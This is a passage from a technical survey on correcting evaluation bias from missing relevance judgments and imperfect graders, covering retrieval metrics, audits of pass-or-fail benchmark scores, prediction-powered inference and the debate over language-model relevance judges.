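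Sakai (2009), in *On the Robustness of Information Retrieval Metrics to Biased Relevance Assessments*, tested nine measures under more realistic conditions than random deletion, by reducing the number of systems in the pool or the number of documents taken from each system. Condensed lists had an advantage under random deletion, but here they were not necessarily better than the ordinary measures. AP′ was still generally better than bpref, so there is little reason to choose bpref for a new study.

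TREC-COVID shows both errors on judgments that were really missing. Fröbe and colleagues compared three dense retrieval systems with the best run from the first round of that task, using nDCG@10:

| System | Unjudged in top ten | Unjudged counted as wrong | Condensed list | After new judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 22.4% | 0.652 | 0.772 | 0.735 |
| ColBERT | 17.2% | 0.680 | 0.770 | 0.734 |
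| TAS-B | 41.0% | 0.481 | 0.705 | 0.555 |
| Best first-round run | 0% | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.679 |

Each method gets one comparison wrong. Counting unjudged documents as wrong puts ANCE behind the first-round run, although ANCE is really 5.6 points ahead. The condensed list puts TAS-B ahead of that run, although TAS-B is really 12.4 points behind. The condensed list's error was largest on topics where between a quarter and a half of TAS-B's top ten was unjudged. TAS-B scored 0.597 on those topics both before and after the new judgments, but the condensed list gave it 0.875.

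By the formula, deletion comes closer to the true precision than the standard score does only if b is more than half of a. In the example, a is 0.67, so more than a third of the unjudged documents would have to be relevant. If b were 25%, the share of relevant documents among those that went unjudged on TREC-COVID, the expected precision would be 0.50. The standard score of 0.40 would then be 0.10 too low, and the condensed score of 0.67 would be 0.17 too high.

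Fröbe and colleagues' leave-out-uniques simulations fit this pattern, although they measured nDCG rather than precision. On Robust04, where 4% of the unjudged documents were relevant, counting unjudged documents as wrong gave a root-mean-square error of 0.058, and condensed lists gave 0.068. On ClueWeb09, where 20% were relevant, the errors were 0.076 and 0.087. On ClueWeb12, where 33% were, condensed lists had the smaller error, 0.092 against 0.113. A researcher who doesn't know b therefore can't tell which score is closer to the truth.

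### Rank-biased precision and its residual

Instead of guessing what the missing judgments would be, a measure can report how much they could change the score. Moffat and Zobel (2008), in *Rank-Biased Precision for Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, introduced a measure that makes this easy. It assumes a reader who looks at the first result and then moves on to each next one with probability p. The score is

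RBP = (1 − p) × the sum over relevant documents of p^(i − 1)

where i is the document's rank. With p = 0.8, a relevant document at rank 1 adds 0.20 to the score and one at rank 5 adds 0.08. Patient readers correspond to a higher p, which gives more weight to lower ranks.

The weights of all ranks add up to 1, so the weights of the unjudged documents show exactly how much is uncertain. This amount is the residual. For the example with p = 0.8, the calculation is:

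- The known relevant documents at ranks 1 and 5 contribute 0.2 × (1 + 0.8⁴), or 0.28. This is the lower bound.
- The unjudged documents at ranks 2 and 4 could add 0.2 × (0.8 + 0.8³), or 0.26.
- Everything below rank 5, which the example doesn't show, could add 0.8⁵, or 0.33.

The score therefore lies between 0.28 and 0.87. This holds whether judgments are missing at random or for a reason, because the upper bound allows for every unjudged document being relevant. The bounds assume only that the existing judgments are right.

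Such a wide range often can't separate two systems. Over half of the residual in the example comes from results below rank 5, so judging more of the list is an easy way to narrow the range. When p is 0.8, judging the first 14 ranks brings the residual below 0.05, but when p is 0.95, that takes 59 ranks. Two systems can sometimes be ordered even if their ranges overlap. If both return the same unjudged document at the same rank, it would add the same amount to both scores and can't change their order.

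Measures that depend on the number of relevant documents don't allow such simple bounds. Fröbe and colleagues give an example with nDCG. A system returns a slightly relevant document followed by an unjudged one, and the pool contains no other relevant document. Counting the unjudged document as irrelevant gives the ranking a perfect score of 1.00. But if that document is more relevant than the first one, the best ordering would put it on top and the true score is 0.80, so counting unjudged documents as irrelevant doesn't always give a lower bound.

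Bounds for nDCG that ignore this problem are rarely wrong in practice, but they leave many comparisons undecided. When Fröbe and colleagues used them to compare systems on individual ClueWeb12 topics, the bounds were right in 99.8% of the comparisons they settled, but they correctly settled only about 55% of all comparisons.

Park, in *Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Precision*, narrowed the range by assuming that every unjudged document is relevant with the same probability, q. The expected contribution of the unjudged documents is then q times the residual, and its variance is

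(1 − p)² × q(1 − q) × the sum over unjudged documents of p^(2(i − 1))

The variance of the mean shrinks in proportion to the number of topics averaged. If 50 topics all had the judgments in the example and q were 25%, the 95% interval for mean RBP would run from about 0.40 to 0.46.

The narrow interval depends almost entirely on q. The expected score would be 0.31 with q at 5% and 0.58 with q at 50%, both far outside that interval. Park also assumes that a document's chance of being relevant doesn't depend on its rank. In simulations of systems that put relevant documents first, the unjudged documents further down contributed less than the formula predicts. Park leaves open how to find the right values. Judging a random sample of the new system's unjudged results would at least give an estimate of q. If 25 of 100 sampled documents were relevant, the 95% interval for q would be about 18% to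 34%.

Sakai points out that the highest possible RBP score varies with the topic. A perfect ranking scores 1 − p^R for a topic with R relevant documents, which for p = 0.8 is 0.20 with one relevant document and 0.89 with ten. Topics with many relevant documents can therefore dominate an average. RBP is also worse than AP or nDCG at detecting statistically significant differences between systems. A researcher can still use it alongside one of those measures to show how much the missing judgments could matter.

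### Measuring the bias on shared topics

Webber and Park (2009), in *Score adjustment for correction of pooling bias*, proposed measuring the bias against a new system directly. Assessors fully judge the new system and the pooled systems on a common set of topics. The bias observed there then serves to adjust the new system's scores on the other topics, where its documents remain partly unjudged. In its simplest form, the calculation is

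adjusted score = score on the other topics + average of (score with all judgments − score with the old systems' judgments only)

where the average is over the shared topics.

Suppose the example is one of ten shared topics, and assessors judge the missing document at rank 2 relevant and the one at rank 4 not relevant. Precision at five rises from 0.40 to 0.60, so the old judgments lowered the system's score by 0.20 on this topic. If the average loss over the ten topics is 0.08 and the system scores 0.35 on 40 other topics, adding the loss gives an adjusted score of 0.43 on those 40. With average precision, the newly found relevant documents can also lower the old systems' scores, so the old systems need the same calculation.

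Estimating the bias from the pooled systems alone, with the leave-out-uniques test, would take less work, but Webber and Park object that this assumes the new system resembles the existing ones. That assumption can fail badly, as it does for the Sabir run on the AQUAINT collection. Raising the run's reduced score of 0.202 to make up for the average loss of 3.2% gives only about 0.209, far short of its original 0.266.

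Webber and Park's adjustment assumes instead that the bias on the shared topics is typical of the others. In resampling experiments on TREC collections, it markedly reduced the error even with few shared topics, and the error fell further as the number of topics grew. It matters that the shared topics are chosen at random, because the loss can vary greatly from topic to topic. If its standard deviation across topics is 0.10, the average over ten shared topics has a standard error of about 0.03, which may be as large as the difference between two systems. *Can Deep Effectiveness Metrics Be Evaluated Using Shallow Judgment Pools?* (2017) assumes that each topic needs its own adjustment, because topics differ in how many relevant documents they have.

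Lipani, Lupu and Hanbury (2016), in *The Curious Incidence of Bias Corrections in the Pool*, tested corrections for precision on 12 TREC collections with different ways of building the pool. These corrections estimate the bias by measuring the new run's effect against the pooled runs. *The Solitude of Relevant Documents in the Pool* adds an estimate of how likely a run is to contribute new relevant documents, based on how this probability varies among the pooled runs. Over 15 collections, this correction came closer than earlier ones to the precision calculated from the original pool. But the original pool is incomplete, and the estimate still comes from systems that contributed to it. The result is therefore better evidence that the correction works for new systems similar to the pooled ones than for systems that search in a new way.

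### What the methods cost and when to use them

| Method | New judgments for a new system | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Unjudged counted as wrong | None | Few unjudged results, or few of them likely to be relevant |
| bpref | None | Comparison with older published bpref scores |
| Condensed list | None | Judgments missing roughly at random, or as a second score beside the standard one |
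| Inferred average precision | None if its documents were in the sampled pool | A new collection with a small budget for judgments |
| RBP with residual | None | Finding out whether missing judgments could change a conclusion |
| Webber and Park's adjustment | All of its unjudged documents on the shared topics | A system that searches differently, tested on many topics |

The builder of a collection has to choose sampling before the assessors start. With sampling, Aslam and colleagues got highly accurate estimates from as little as 2% of the usual judgments, which for TREC-8 would be about 1,700 instead of 86,830. But the estimates are only for systems whose results were in the sampled pool. Fröbe and colleagues point out that a document that only a later system retrieves may have no defined probability of having been sampled.

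The easiest useful step when testing a new system on an existing collection is to report both the standard and condensed scores. On TREC-COVID, the true score of every dense system lay between the two. But the true score would be higher than both if a system's unjudged results were better than its judged ones. If the two scores lead to the same conclusion and few results are unjudged, new judgments may be unnecessary.

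If they lead to different conclusions, the researcher needs new judgments, though often only a modest number for a measure such as nDCG@10. Across 50 topics, ANCE's top ten results included a total of about 112 unjudged documents, and TAS-B's about 205. Judging them all takes less work than developing a correction and leaves nothing to estimate, although new assessors may apply a different standard from the original ones. Webber and Park's method is worth using when the measure covers hundreds of results per topic, or when there are too many topics to judge in full. It doesn't depend on ranked lists, so the same idea can also be applied to pass-or-fail scores on agent benchmarks.

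## Correcting pass-or-fail scores

Bpref and condensed lists, which skip unjudged documents, have no counterpart on a benchmark that records only pass or fail. Almost every failure is unchecked, so skipping unchecked outputs would drop the failures and give every system a score of 100%.

Bounds also apply to pass-or-fail scores, but they are very wide. Suppose a system passes 350 of 500 tasks and every pass is valid. Its true score could be anywhere from 70%, if all 150 failures are real, to 100%, if none are. A builder can narrow the range by identifying failures that no one would dispute. If the system submitted nothing on 60 of the tasks, for instance, the upper limit falls to 88%, but the range is still far too wide to separate two competing systems.

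Random sampling carries over well from retrieval to pass-or-fail scores, and is even simpler here because there are no ranks to weight. The adjustment that Webber and Park proposed also carries over well. It involves rechecking a system's outputs on a random set of shared tasks and correcting its score on the rest by the average error. Both methods need new human work for each new system, but neither needs a record of which failures are unjudged.

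### Estimating a score from a sample of failures

Suppose an auditor picks 50 of the system's 150 failures at random and finds that six, or 12%, are correct. At that rate, 18 of the 150 failures are wrong rejections. Adding them to the 350 passes gives 368 correct outputs, so the score rises from 70% to 73.6%.

Six is a small count, so the estimate needs an interval. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would make six in 50 unsurprising, meaning that the observed 12% lies within 1.96 standard errors of that rate. The standard error is calculated from the true rate being tested. The lowest rate that qualifies is 5.6%, where the standard error is 3.3 points, and the highest is 23.8%, where it is 6.0 points. These rates correspond to about 8 to 36 of the 150 failures, which puts the corrected score between about 72% and 77%. This range is slightly too wide because the auditor has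 already checked a third of the failures, leaving only 100 in doubt.

The interval doesn't account for reviewers' mistakes. Even a low error rate matters because real failures far outnumber wrong rejections. If reviewers mistake 5% of real failures for correct work, about two of the six rejections they judged wrong were right, and the corrected score should be 72.2%. The recheck of expert labels in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* showed that experts do make this kind of mistake.

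### Auditing the passes too

An audit of failures can only raise a score, because it doesn't check for incorrect outputs that passed. Suppose the auditor also checks 50 of the 350 passes and finds that four are wrong. At that 8% rate, about 28 of the 350 passes are wrong. The estimate becomes 350 + 18 − 28 = 340 correct outputs, or 68%, which is below the benchmark's original score.

In general,

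corrected score = s(1 − w) + (1 − s)r

where s is the pass rate, w is the share of audited passes that are wrong, and r is the share of audited failures that are correct. With n_p audited passes and n_f audited failures, the standard error is approximately

√(s²w(1 − w)/n_p + (1 − s)²r(1 − r)/n_f)

In the example, the standard error is 3.0 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 62% to 74%. The 100 audits are therefore too few to show whether the original 70% was too high or too low. Most of the uncertainty comes from the passes, because there are more passes than failures. The best split of 100 audits would be about 66 passes and 34 failures, but it would narrow the interval by only about 0.3 points on each side.

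Auditing passes is especially important when a model judge does the grading. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on graders, cites a model judge with a wrong acceptance rate of 33.6% and a wrong rejection rate of 16.2% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. On WebArena, the official rules scored Qwen2.5-VL too low, but a GPT-4o judge tested by Lù and colleagues scored it too high, putting its success rate at 52.6% when experts put it at 33.3%. Auditing only the attempts that judge marked as failures would have raised the inflated score further.

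Model graders can also be too strict. The same review describes one that accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A single accuracy figure can hide such differences, so *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) suggests reporting the two kinds of error separately.

### Combining automatic grades with human labels

Since 2025, several papers have studied how best to estimate a system's accuracy from an imperfect grader and a small sample of human labels. Most of them concern model judges, but the mathematics also applies to hidden tests. Lee and colleagues use the Rogan–Gladen correction, which solves the observed-score formula for the true solve rate:

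p = (observed score − g)/(1 − f − g)

In the worked example, the grader rejected 18 of 340 correct outputs, so f is 5.3%. It passed 28 of 160 incorrect outputs, so g is 17.5%. The formula gives 0.525/0.772, or 68%, the same as before.

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating f and g. In its simplest form, it takes the pass rate on all tasks and adds the average difference between the human label and the automatic grade on the labelled outputs. This is the same calculation as Webber and Park's adjustment, although it comes from a different literature. A later version adds a factor, λ, that controls how much weight the grader gets:

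estimate = share correct in the labelled sample + λ × (pass rate on all tasks − pass rate in the labelled sample)

The estimate uses only the human labels when λ is 0 and takes its simplest form when λ is 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the grader is biased. This is because a random sample has, on average, the same pass rate as the full set, so the bracket averages to zero.

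The bracket helps when a sample is unrepresentative. Suppose people label 100 random outputs, of which 76 are passes, although the overall pass rate is 70%. They find that 70 of the passes and three of the 24 failures are correct, or 73% of the sample. That figure is probably too high, because the sample contains too many passes. With λ at 1, the estimate falls by the full six-point difference in pass rates, to 67%.

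*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* derives the λ that gives the smallest variance. For pass-or-fail grades, it is the share of passes that are correct minus the share of failures that are correct, here 0.92 − 0.125, or about 0.80. This λ gives an estimate of 68.2%, exactly the same as the corrected-score formula above, so an auditor who uses that formula is already using the most efficient method for large samples. With 100 human labels and no grader, the margin would be about nine points on each side instead of six.

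The choice of estimator matters most when the grader is poor. *Efficient Inference* compared the methods on human preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with labels for about 10% of each set, or 40 to 50 comparisons. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide on average for the most efficient estimators and 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen. Rogan–Gladen's intervals were so wide because it divides by 1 − f − g, which was between 0.14 and 0.46 for the weak judges in that experiment. In the worked example, where 1 − f − g is 0.77, the 95% margins with 100 random labels would be about seven points for Rogan–Gladen and six for the most efficient estimators.

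Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for a different reason. It can reuse labels from another set of outputs. Suppose a second system truly solves 85% of the tasks and the grader has the same f and g on its work. Its observed score is about 83.1%, and Rogan–Gladen recovers the true 85%. Reusing the first system's audit shares (92% of passes and 12% of failures correct) would give only 78.5%. Larger shares of both passes and failures are correct for a stronger system, so the first system's shares don't apply to it.

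But f and g don't always transfer either. Fiedler also tried the corrections on the biology comparison where raw verdicts ranked Gemma 3 12B below Qwen 2.5 7B. With one set of error rates for both models, Rogan–Gladen put Gemma 33.0 points behind, further from its true lead of 4.8 points than the raw verdicts had. With separate error rates for each model, the estimate was close to zero, but its interval ran from −64 to +53 points. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead.

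In mathematics, the two models performed almost equally, and the judge's reliability did not differ clearly between them. Correcting with shared error rates still wrongly made Gemma appear 8.9 points worse, while prediction-powered inference put the gap at 0.9 points, with an interval that included the true difference. Fiedler therefore recommends labelling outputs from every system, reporting 1 − f − g for each, and making weaker claims when this value is low or differs between systems.

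The labels should come from people or from a direct check of the result. A second model is a poor substitute because it may make the same mistakes as the grader. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often.

### Comparing two systems

Auditing only one system's failures can bias a comparison in that system's favour. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), which corrected a benchmark of data-pipeline tasks, began with the failures of one agent, SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It acknowledges that other agents' failures might reveal other faults. The researchers also ran a second agent on the corrected tasks, but corrections based on one agent's failures are most likely to recover credit for solutions like that agent's.

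A fair comparison audits both systems on the same tasks. The auditor removes names and other identifying marks, shuffles the outputs, and hides the benchmark's verdicts from the reviewers. Suppose system A passes 360 of 500 tasks and system B passes 340, a lead of four points for A. The tasks then fall into four groups, and the auditor can check every task on which the verdicts differ and a random sample of the others:

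| Benchmark's verdicts | Tasks | Audited | Result of the audit | A's estimated true lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A passes | 50 | 50 | B also correct on 12 | 38 tasks |
| Only B passes | 30 | 30 | A also correct on 3 | −27 tasks |
| Both fail | 110 | 40 | Only B correct on 3, only A on 1 | −5.5 tasks |
| Both pass | 310 | 60 | Only A wrong on 2, only B on 2 | 0 tasks |

The lead shrinks from 20 tasks to about 5.5, or 1.1 points, with a margin of error of about four points, so the audit doesn't establish which system is better. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from tasks where both systems received the same verdict, and most of it from tasks that both passed.

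The first two rows also let us test whether the grader treats the systems differently. On 15 tasks, both outputs were correct but the grader rejected only one of them. It rejected B's output 12 times and A's three times. If it were equally likely to reject either one, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3.5% of the time. This is fairly good evidence of a bias against B, and differences in task difficulty can't explain it, because both systems solved all 15 tasks.

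When comparing two of the best coding agents, an auditor can practically check every task on which their verdicts differ. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that the leaders on SWE-bench Verified all solve the same 285 of 500 tasks and fail the same 51, so any two leaders can differ on at most 164 tasks. SWE-bench publishes a verdict for every task in every submission, so the auditor can identify the tasks to check without running the agents again.

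An auditor who instead draws separate random samples of failures can calculate the necessary number in advance. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, it is approximately

failures per system = 7.85 × [r_A(1 − r_A) + r_B(1 − r_B)] / (r_A − r_B)²

where r_A and r_B are the shares of each system's failures that are correct. The table applies this to two systems that both truly solve 70% of the tasks, with no wrong acceptances:

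| Wrong rejection rate f, A and B | Share of failures that are correct, A and B | False lead for A | Failures to audit per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 15% | 4.5% and 25.9% | 9.1 points | 40 |
| 5% and 15% | 10.4% and 25.9% | 7.0 points | 94 |
| 5% and 10% | 10.4% and 18.9% | 3.5 points | 271 |
| 2% and 5% | 4.5% and 10.4% | 2.1 points | 298 |

A moderate audit can detect a large bias, but the last two rows require more failures than a 500-task benchmark would have, since each system would fail only about 160 to 200 tasks. The auditor could check every failure and correct the scores on those 500 tasks, but would have only weak evidence that the same bias exists on other tasks. Small leads between top systems are often about the size of the biases in those two rows.

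Simulations take less work but can miss this kind of bias. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking work, estimated its grader's error rates from 1,356 human-labelled criteria, then rescored the models 500 times with random errors at those rates. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 stayed in first and second place every time. The error rates depended on the type of criterion and the original verdict, but not on the model. The simulation therefore shows that the top two keep their places when errors are equally common for every model, but it can't detect a grader that is harsher on one of them.

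In retrieval research, Cormack and Lynam (2007) objected in *Power and Bias of Subset Pooling Strategies* that Kendall's tau mixes chance errors with systematic ones. They proposed counting the statistically significant differences that point in the opposite direction from the full judgments. Fiedler's biology comparison would count as one of these. They also found that, for the same effort, judging a few documents on many topics gave more statistical power than judging many documents on a few topics. Benchmark audits would probably also gain more power from checking a few attempts on many tasks, because several attempts at one task often run into the same faulty test.

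### Leaving out one developer's solutions

The leave-out-uniques test needs several references per task, which some benchmarks now have, but no new labels. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) grades models against one to 18 award-winning human papers per task and averages the results. On a task about momentum in tennis, ten of the 11 papers conclude that the data support momentum and one concludes that they don't. A model scores 0.909 if it agrees with the majority and 0.091 if it agrees with the dissenting paper. If the dissenting paper had been the only reference, the majority's answer would have scored zero.

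If models supplied some of the accepted solutions, and the benchmark records which model supplied each, the builder can adapt the test as follows:

1. Score one developer's models against all the accepted solutions.
2. Remove the solutions that only this developer's models supplied.
3. Score the same models again and note the drop.
4. Restore the solutions and repeat for every other developer.

If a model passes 350 of 500 tasks when graded against all the solutions, but only 330 when its developer's solutions are removed, it would have scored 66% instead of 70% as a newcomer. Removing all of a developer's solutions, rather than just one model's, follows the stricter version of the test used in retrieval. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) also removes whole teams as well as single systems. The largest drop deserves as much attention as the average,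 as it does on AQUAINT.

The second step is harder when the references are tests. If a builder loosened a test after seeing a developer's solution, deleting the solution doesn't make the test strict again. The builder has to record which solution prompted each change, or rewrite the tests without that developer's solutions. *SWEPatchTest* is suitable for the second approach because it has 27,749 correct patches from several families of models, about 45 per task. A builder could write tests that accept the patches from all developers but one, then count how many of the remaining developer's patches those tests reject. The count would miss any correct patches that the official tests rejected, because the dataset doesn't include them.

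*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how efficiently models reason, uses a related check. It measures each model's effort against a standard set by a pool of reference models, leaving that model out of the pool when scoring it. It also split the pool in half at random 200 times and found that the ranking was very stable on all but one benchmark, where it was moderately stable. These results apply to measures of effort and don't test for wrong rejections.

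As in retrieval, the test reveals little when the contributors work alike, and there is good evidence that coding models often do. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) found that a GPT model and a DeepSeek model submitted identical patches on 36% of the SWE-bench tasks that both solved. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined 350 SWE-bench tasks that at least two models solved and found that on 93.7% of them, every successful model changed exactly the same functions.

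Part of this similarity may come from the tests. Both studies counted only patches that passed, and a narrow test removes unusual patches before the comparison. *Coherence Collapse* did find some passing patches that fixed a bug in a completely different part of the code from the reference patch, so other solutions exist.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *DivAlgo* (2026) pooled programming solutions from 24 models and found that the models consistently favoured the more popular of the human approaches. Even when the researchers steered the models towards both representative human solutions, their solutions were less varied than the full set of human ones. A builder can make the test more demanding by removing all the models' solutions at once and scoring the models against the human solutions alone. A large drop in scores would show that the human references miss methods that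 models use, but we could infer little from a small drop about methods that neither the people nor the models had tried.

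## Adding new systems' correct solutions to the references

The corrections described so far estimate how much credit a new system has lost. A more direct remedy is to check the new system's solutions, add the correct ones to the references, and score every system again.

The old systems need to be rescored too, because their ranking can change. Suppose system A has an average precision of 0.60 on one topic and 0.30 on another, for a mean of 0.45, while system B has 0.40 and 0.44, for a mean of 0.42. The first topic has four known relevant documents, and a new system finds four more that neither A nor B retrieved. Adding these to the references halves both systems' average precision on that topic, to 0.30 and 0.20. A's mean falls to 0.30 and B's to 0.32, which puts B ahead even though neither system's results changed.

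### Predicting the missing judgments

Judging every new document takes a lot of work, so *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements* (Buttcher, Clarke et al., 2007) tried to predict the missing judgments from the existing ones.

They first measured the bias on TREC's 2006 terabyte task, using 42 runs from 20 groups. Slides from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics include their results. In the leave-out-uniques test, runs moved by an average of 1.5 places in the ranking by average precision, and one fell by ten. Bpref was biased in the other direction and raised one run by 14 places. Removing all the manual runs from the pool had a larger effect. It reduced the number of relevant documents from 5,893 to 4,373, and one manual run fell 13 places by average precision.

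To fill the holes, they trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on the documents that assessors had judged. One common type, logistic regression, gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a document, counting rare and frequently repeated words more heavily. If the total is s, then

probability of relevance = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 2 gives 88%. The predicted judgments led to more accurate evaluations than bpref and similar measures, especially when there were many human judgments but they were highly biased against some systems. The classifier then has plenty of examples to learn from.

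Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, recalls that the method worked less well when the classifier had to label every document down to rank 1,000 instead of only the highly ranked ones. The method also relies on words, so a classifier trained on the pooled articles might have missed the same relevant articles that most runs missed in the AQUAINT collection, because those articles used fewer of the expected words.

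Rahman and Elsayed (2018), in *Efficient Test Collection Construction via Active Learning*, also used the classifier to choose which documents people judge next. They selected either the document most likely to be relevant or the one whose probability of relevance was closest to 50%. They retrained the classifier after each batch of judgments and corrected for the scarcity of relevant documents in the training data. On four TREC collections, their method did much better than their recreation of the 2007 method.

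### Filling holes with language models

A language model can label documents for a topic that has no human judgments. In *Completing Missing Annotation*, Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026) used this to fill in missing relevance labels in seven datasets from two retrieval benchmarks, BEIR and RobustQA. They collected the top ten passages that each of 25 systems retrieved for 3,657 queries and had a model discard the obviously irrelevant ones, which left 116,622 query-passage pairs to label.

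Their method, DREAM, uses two copies of the model Llama 3.3. One starts from the position that the passage is relevant, and the other that it isn't. Each copy receives the query, its accepted answers and the passage, criticises the opposing position, and gives a label with reasons. If the labels differ, each copy sees the other's reasons and labels the passage once more. If the labels still differ, people decide, using the copies' arguments.

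The researchers tested the method on 700 pairs that experts had labelled. The accuracy figures leave out the cases that an automatic method passed on to people:

| Method | Sent to people | Irrelevant passages labelled correctly | Relevant passages labelled correctly | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0% | 50.2% | 97.5% | 73.9% |
| One model that passes on unsure cases | 3.5% | 74.5% | 89.6% | 82.1% |
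| The same, passing on more cases | 50.0% | 94.1% | 98.4% | 96.3% |
| DREAM | 3.5% | 91.9% | 98.4% | 95.2% |
| Three crowd workers, majority vote | 100% | 89.9% | 97.8% | 93.8% |

A single model labeled half of the irrelevant passages relevant. Disagreement between the two copies was a much better sign of a difficult case than one model's stated confidence. The arguments also raised the crowd workers' accuracy on the difficult cases from 87.3% to 92.0%.

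DREAM labelled 29,824 passages as relevant that the datasets had not marked, more than four times the 6,976 they had marked, and the human labour cost only about $506. However, many of the new labels are probably wrong. DREAM accepted 8.1% of the irrelevant passages in the test, and irrelevant passages were far more common than relevant ones among the 116,622 pairs. At that rate, about 7,600 of the 29,824 passages, or a quarter, would be irrelevant.

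On average, 17.1% of a system's top ten results were holes. The share was 6.5% for Contriever, an early dense retrieval system, 14.6% for BM25 and 20.8% for Arctic, a dense system from 2024. It was highest, at 22.3%, for a system that rewrites the query before passing it to BM25. Ban and colleagues conclude that the old labels underestimate advanced systems. But a better system retrieves more relevant passages, both marked and unmarked, so more holes don't necessarily mean a larger loss of credit. After the repair, the share of queries with at least one relevant passage in the top ten rose by 11 percentage points for Arctic and 23 for BM25. Arctic had usually retrieved a marked passage before the repair, so further ones made no difference to this measure. The repair still changed the rank of 20 of the 25 systems.

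The last systems added to the pool contributed almost no new relevant passages, and the researchers take this as a sign that future systems will get fair scores. This evidence has the same weakness as the leave-out-uniques test. In the pool, 13 of the 25 systems reorder the results of BM25 or ANCE or rewrite queries for BM25, so a system that searches differently could still find passages nobody has labelled.

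It is safer to judge each new system's results when the system is added. In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 label the top 100 results of 11 systems on four datasets. When they add a system, GPT-4.1 labels only the documents it hasn't labelled before. Because the systems retrieved many of the same documents, this took about 650,000 judgments instead of 1.9 million.

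To measure the harm from skipping this step, they ran the leave-out-uniques test on each of six families of systems:

| Dataset | Largest loss in nDCG@10 | Pairs of systems in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 0.055 | 10 |
| FiQA (finance questions) | 0.033 | 8 |
| FinRAGBench-V (financial documents) | 0.012 | 1 |
| Natural Questions | 0.008 | 0 |

Judging the newcomers' documents removed all 19 errors, but the same judge's labels for the full pool appear to have served as the truth. If so, restoring the missing labels was bound to restore the order. The comparison with human judgments is more informative. By nDCG@10, GPT-4.1's labels put 78% of the pairs of systems in the same order as human judgments did on TREC-COVID, and 89% to 91% on the other datasets. Nelson and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of the disagreements to chance variation in the human-based scores.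 Judging all the documents therefore removes the bias caused by missing labels, but it doesn't correct any bias in how the judge labels them.

### The dispute over model judges of relevance

At TREC 2024, Upadhyay and colleagues compared human judgments with those of UMBRELA, a tool that uses a language model to grade passages. They ranked 75 runs using each set of judgments, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.89. They concluded that UMBRELA's judgments "can replace fully manual judgments to accurately capture run-level effectiveness".

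Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, disagree. They point out that very weak runs are easy to place, which raises tau for the whole list. Among the top 20 runs, tau was only 0.51, so people and UMBRELA disagreed about the order of 24% of the pairs. These are the comparisons that matter to someone who claims to have improved on the best systems. Still, top runs have similar scores and people judged only 27 queries, so two groups of human assessors might also have disagreed often. Without knowing how often they would disagree, it is unclear how much of the 24% is due to the model's errors.

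Their other evidence is harder to dismiss. Clarke's team at Waterloo submitted a run designed to exploit the automatic judge, UMBRELA. The team pooled the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o judge them, and ranked them mainly by its judgments. The run ranked 5th when judged by UMBRELA but 28th when judged by people.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team used UMBRELA to reorder its results. The runs improved according to human judgments, so UMBRELA is a good search tool, but it could no longer be used to measure them. Twelve runs scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA and only 0.68 to 0.72 under human judgments, and among the top five runs tau was −0.40. The simulation is an extreme case because the runs were reordered using the same labels later used to grade them. A real system built on a similar model would share only some of the judge's errors.

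The same effect appears when the overlap is less deliberate. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) used re-rankers, which are models that reorder search results, as judges. Each judge scored the re-ranker it was based on highest, then others from the same family, then the rest.

Soboroff argues more generally that no system can score better than the answer key. Suppose ten documents are truly relevant, and a judge recognises eight of them but also accepts two irrelevant ones. A system that returns the judge's ten documents has a precision of 1.0, while one that returns the ten truly relevant documents has a precision of 0.8. If a model writes the judgments, a better model released later will lose credit for being right where the old one was wrong.

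Soboroff acknowledges that human judgments also impose a ceiling. He accepts it because search systems exist to meet people's needs, so human performance is a sensible ideal. The ceiling also matters less when all the systems are much worse than the judge.

*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) raises the worry about circular evaluation but offers two possible replies. One is that the judge may be too expensive to use as a search system. This reply fails if a system runs the judge on only a few promising documents, as the Waterloo team did. The other is that the judge may have information the systems lack. Soboroff accepts this second reply and therefore exempts the 2007 classifiers, which had learned from human judgments on the same topics. Running a program or checking a proof can also provide such information.

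Later results support limited use of model judges. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) summarises research in which model and human judgments ranked systems similarly overall but less so on individual topics. In a specialised Brazilian collection, *NormasTCU* (2026) found model judgments adequate for comparing systems by nDCG@10 but not by precision or recall at ten. Soboroff also cites a study in which models often accepted irrelevant passages that contained words from the query. Such judges would favour systems that match words, a bias that holes in the old pools already create.

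### Learning one assessor's standard

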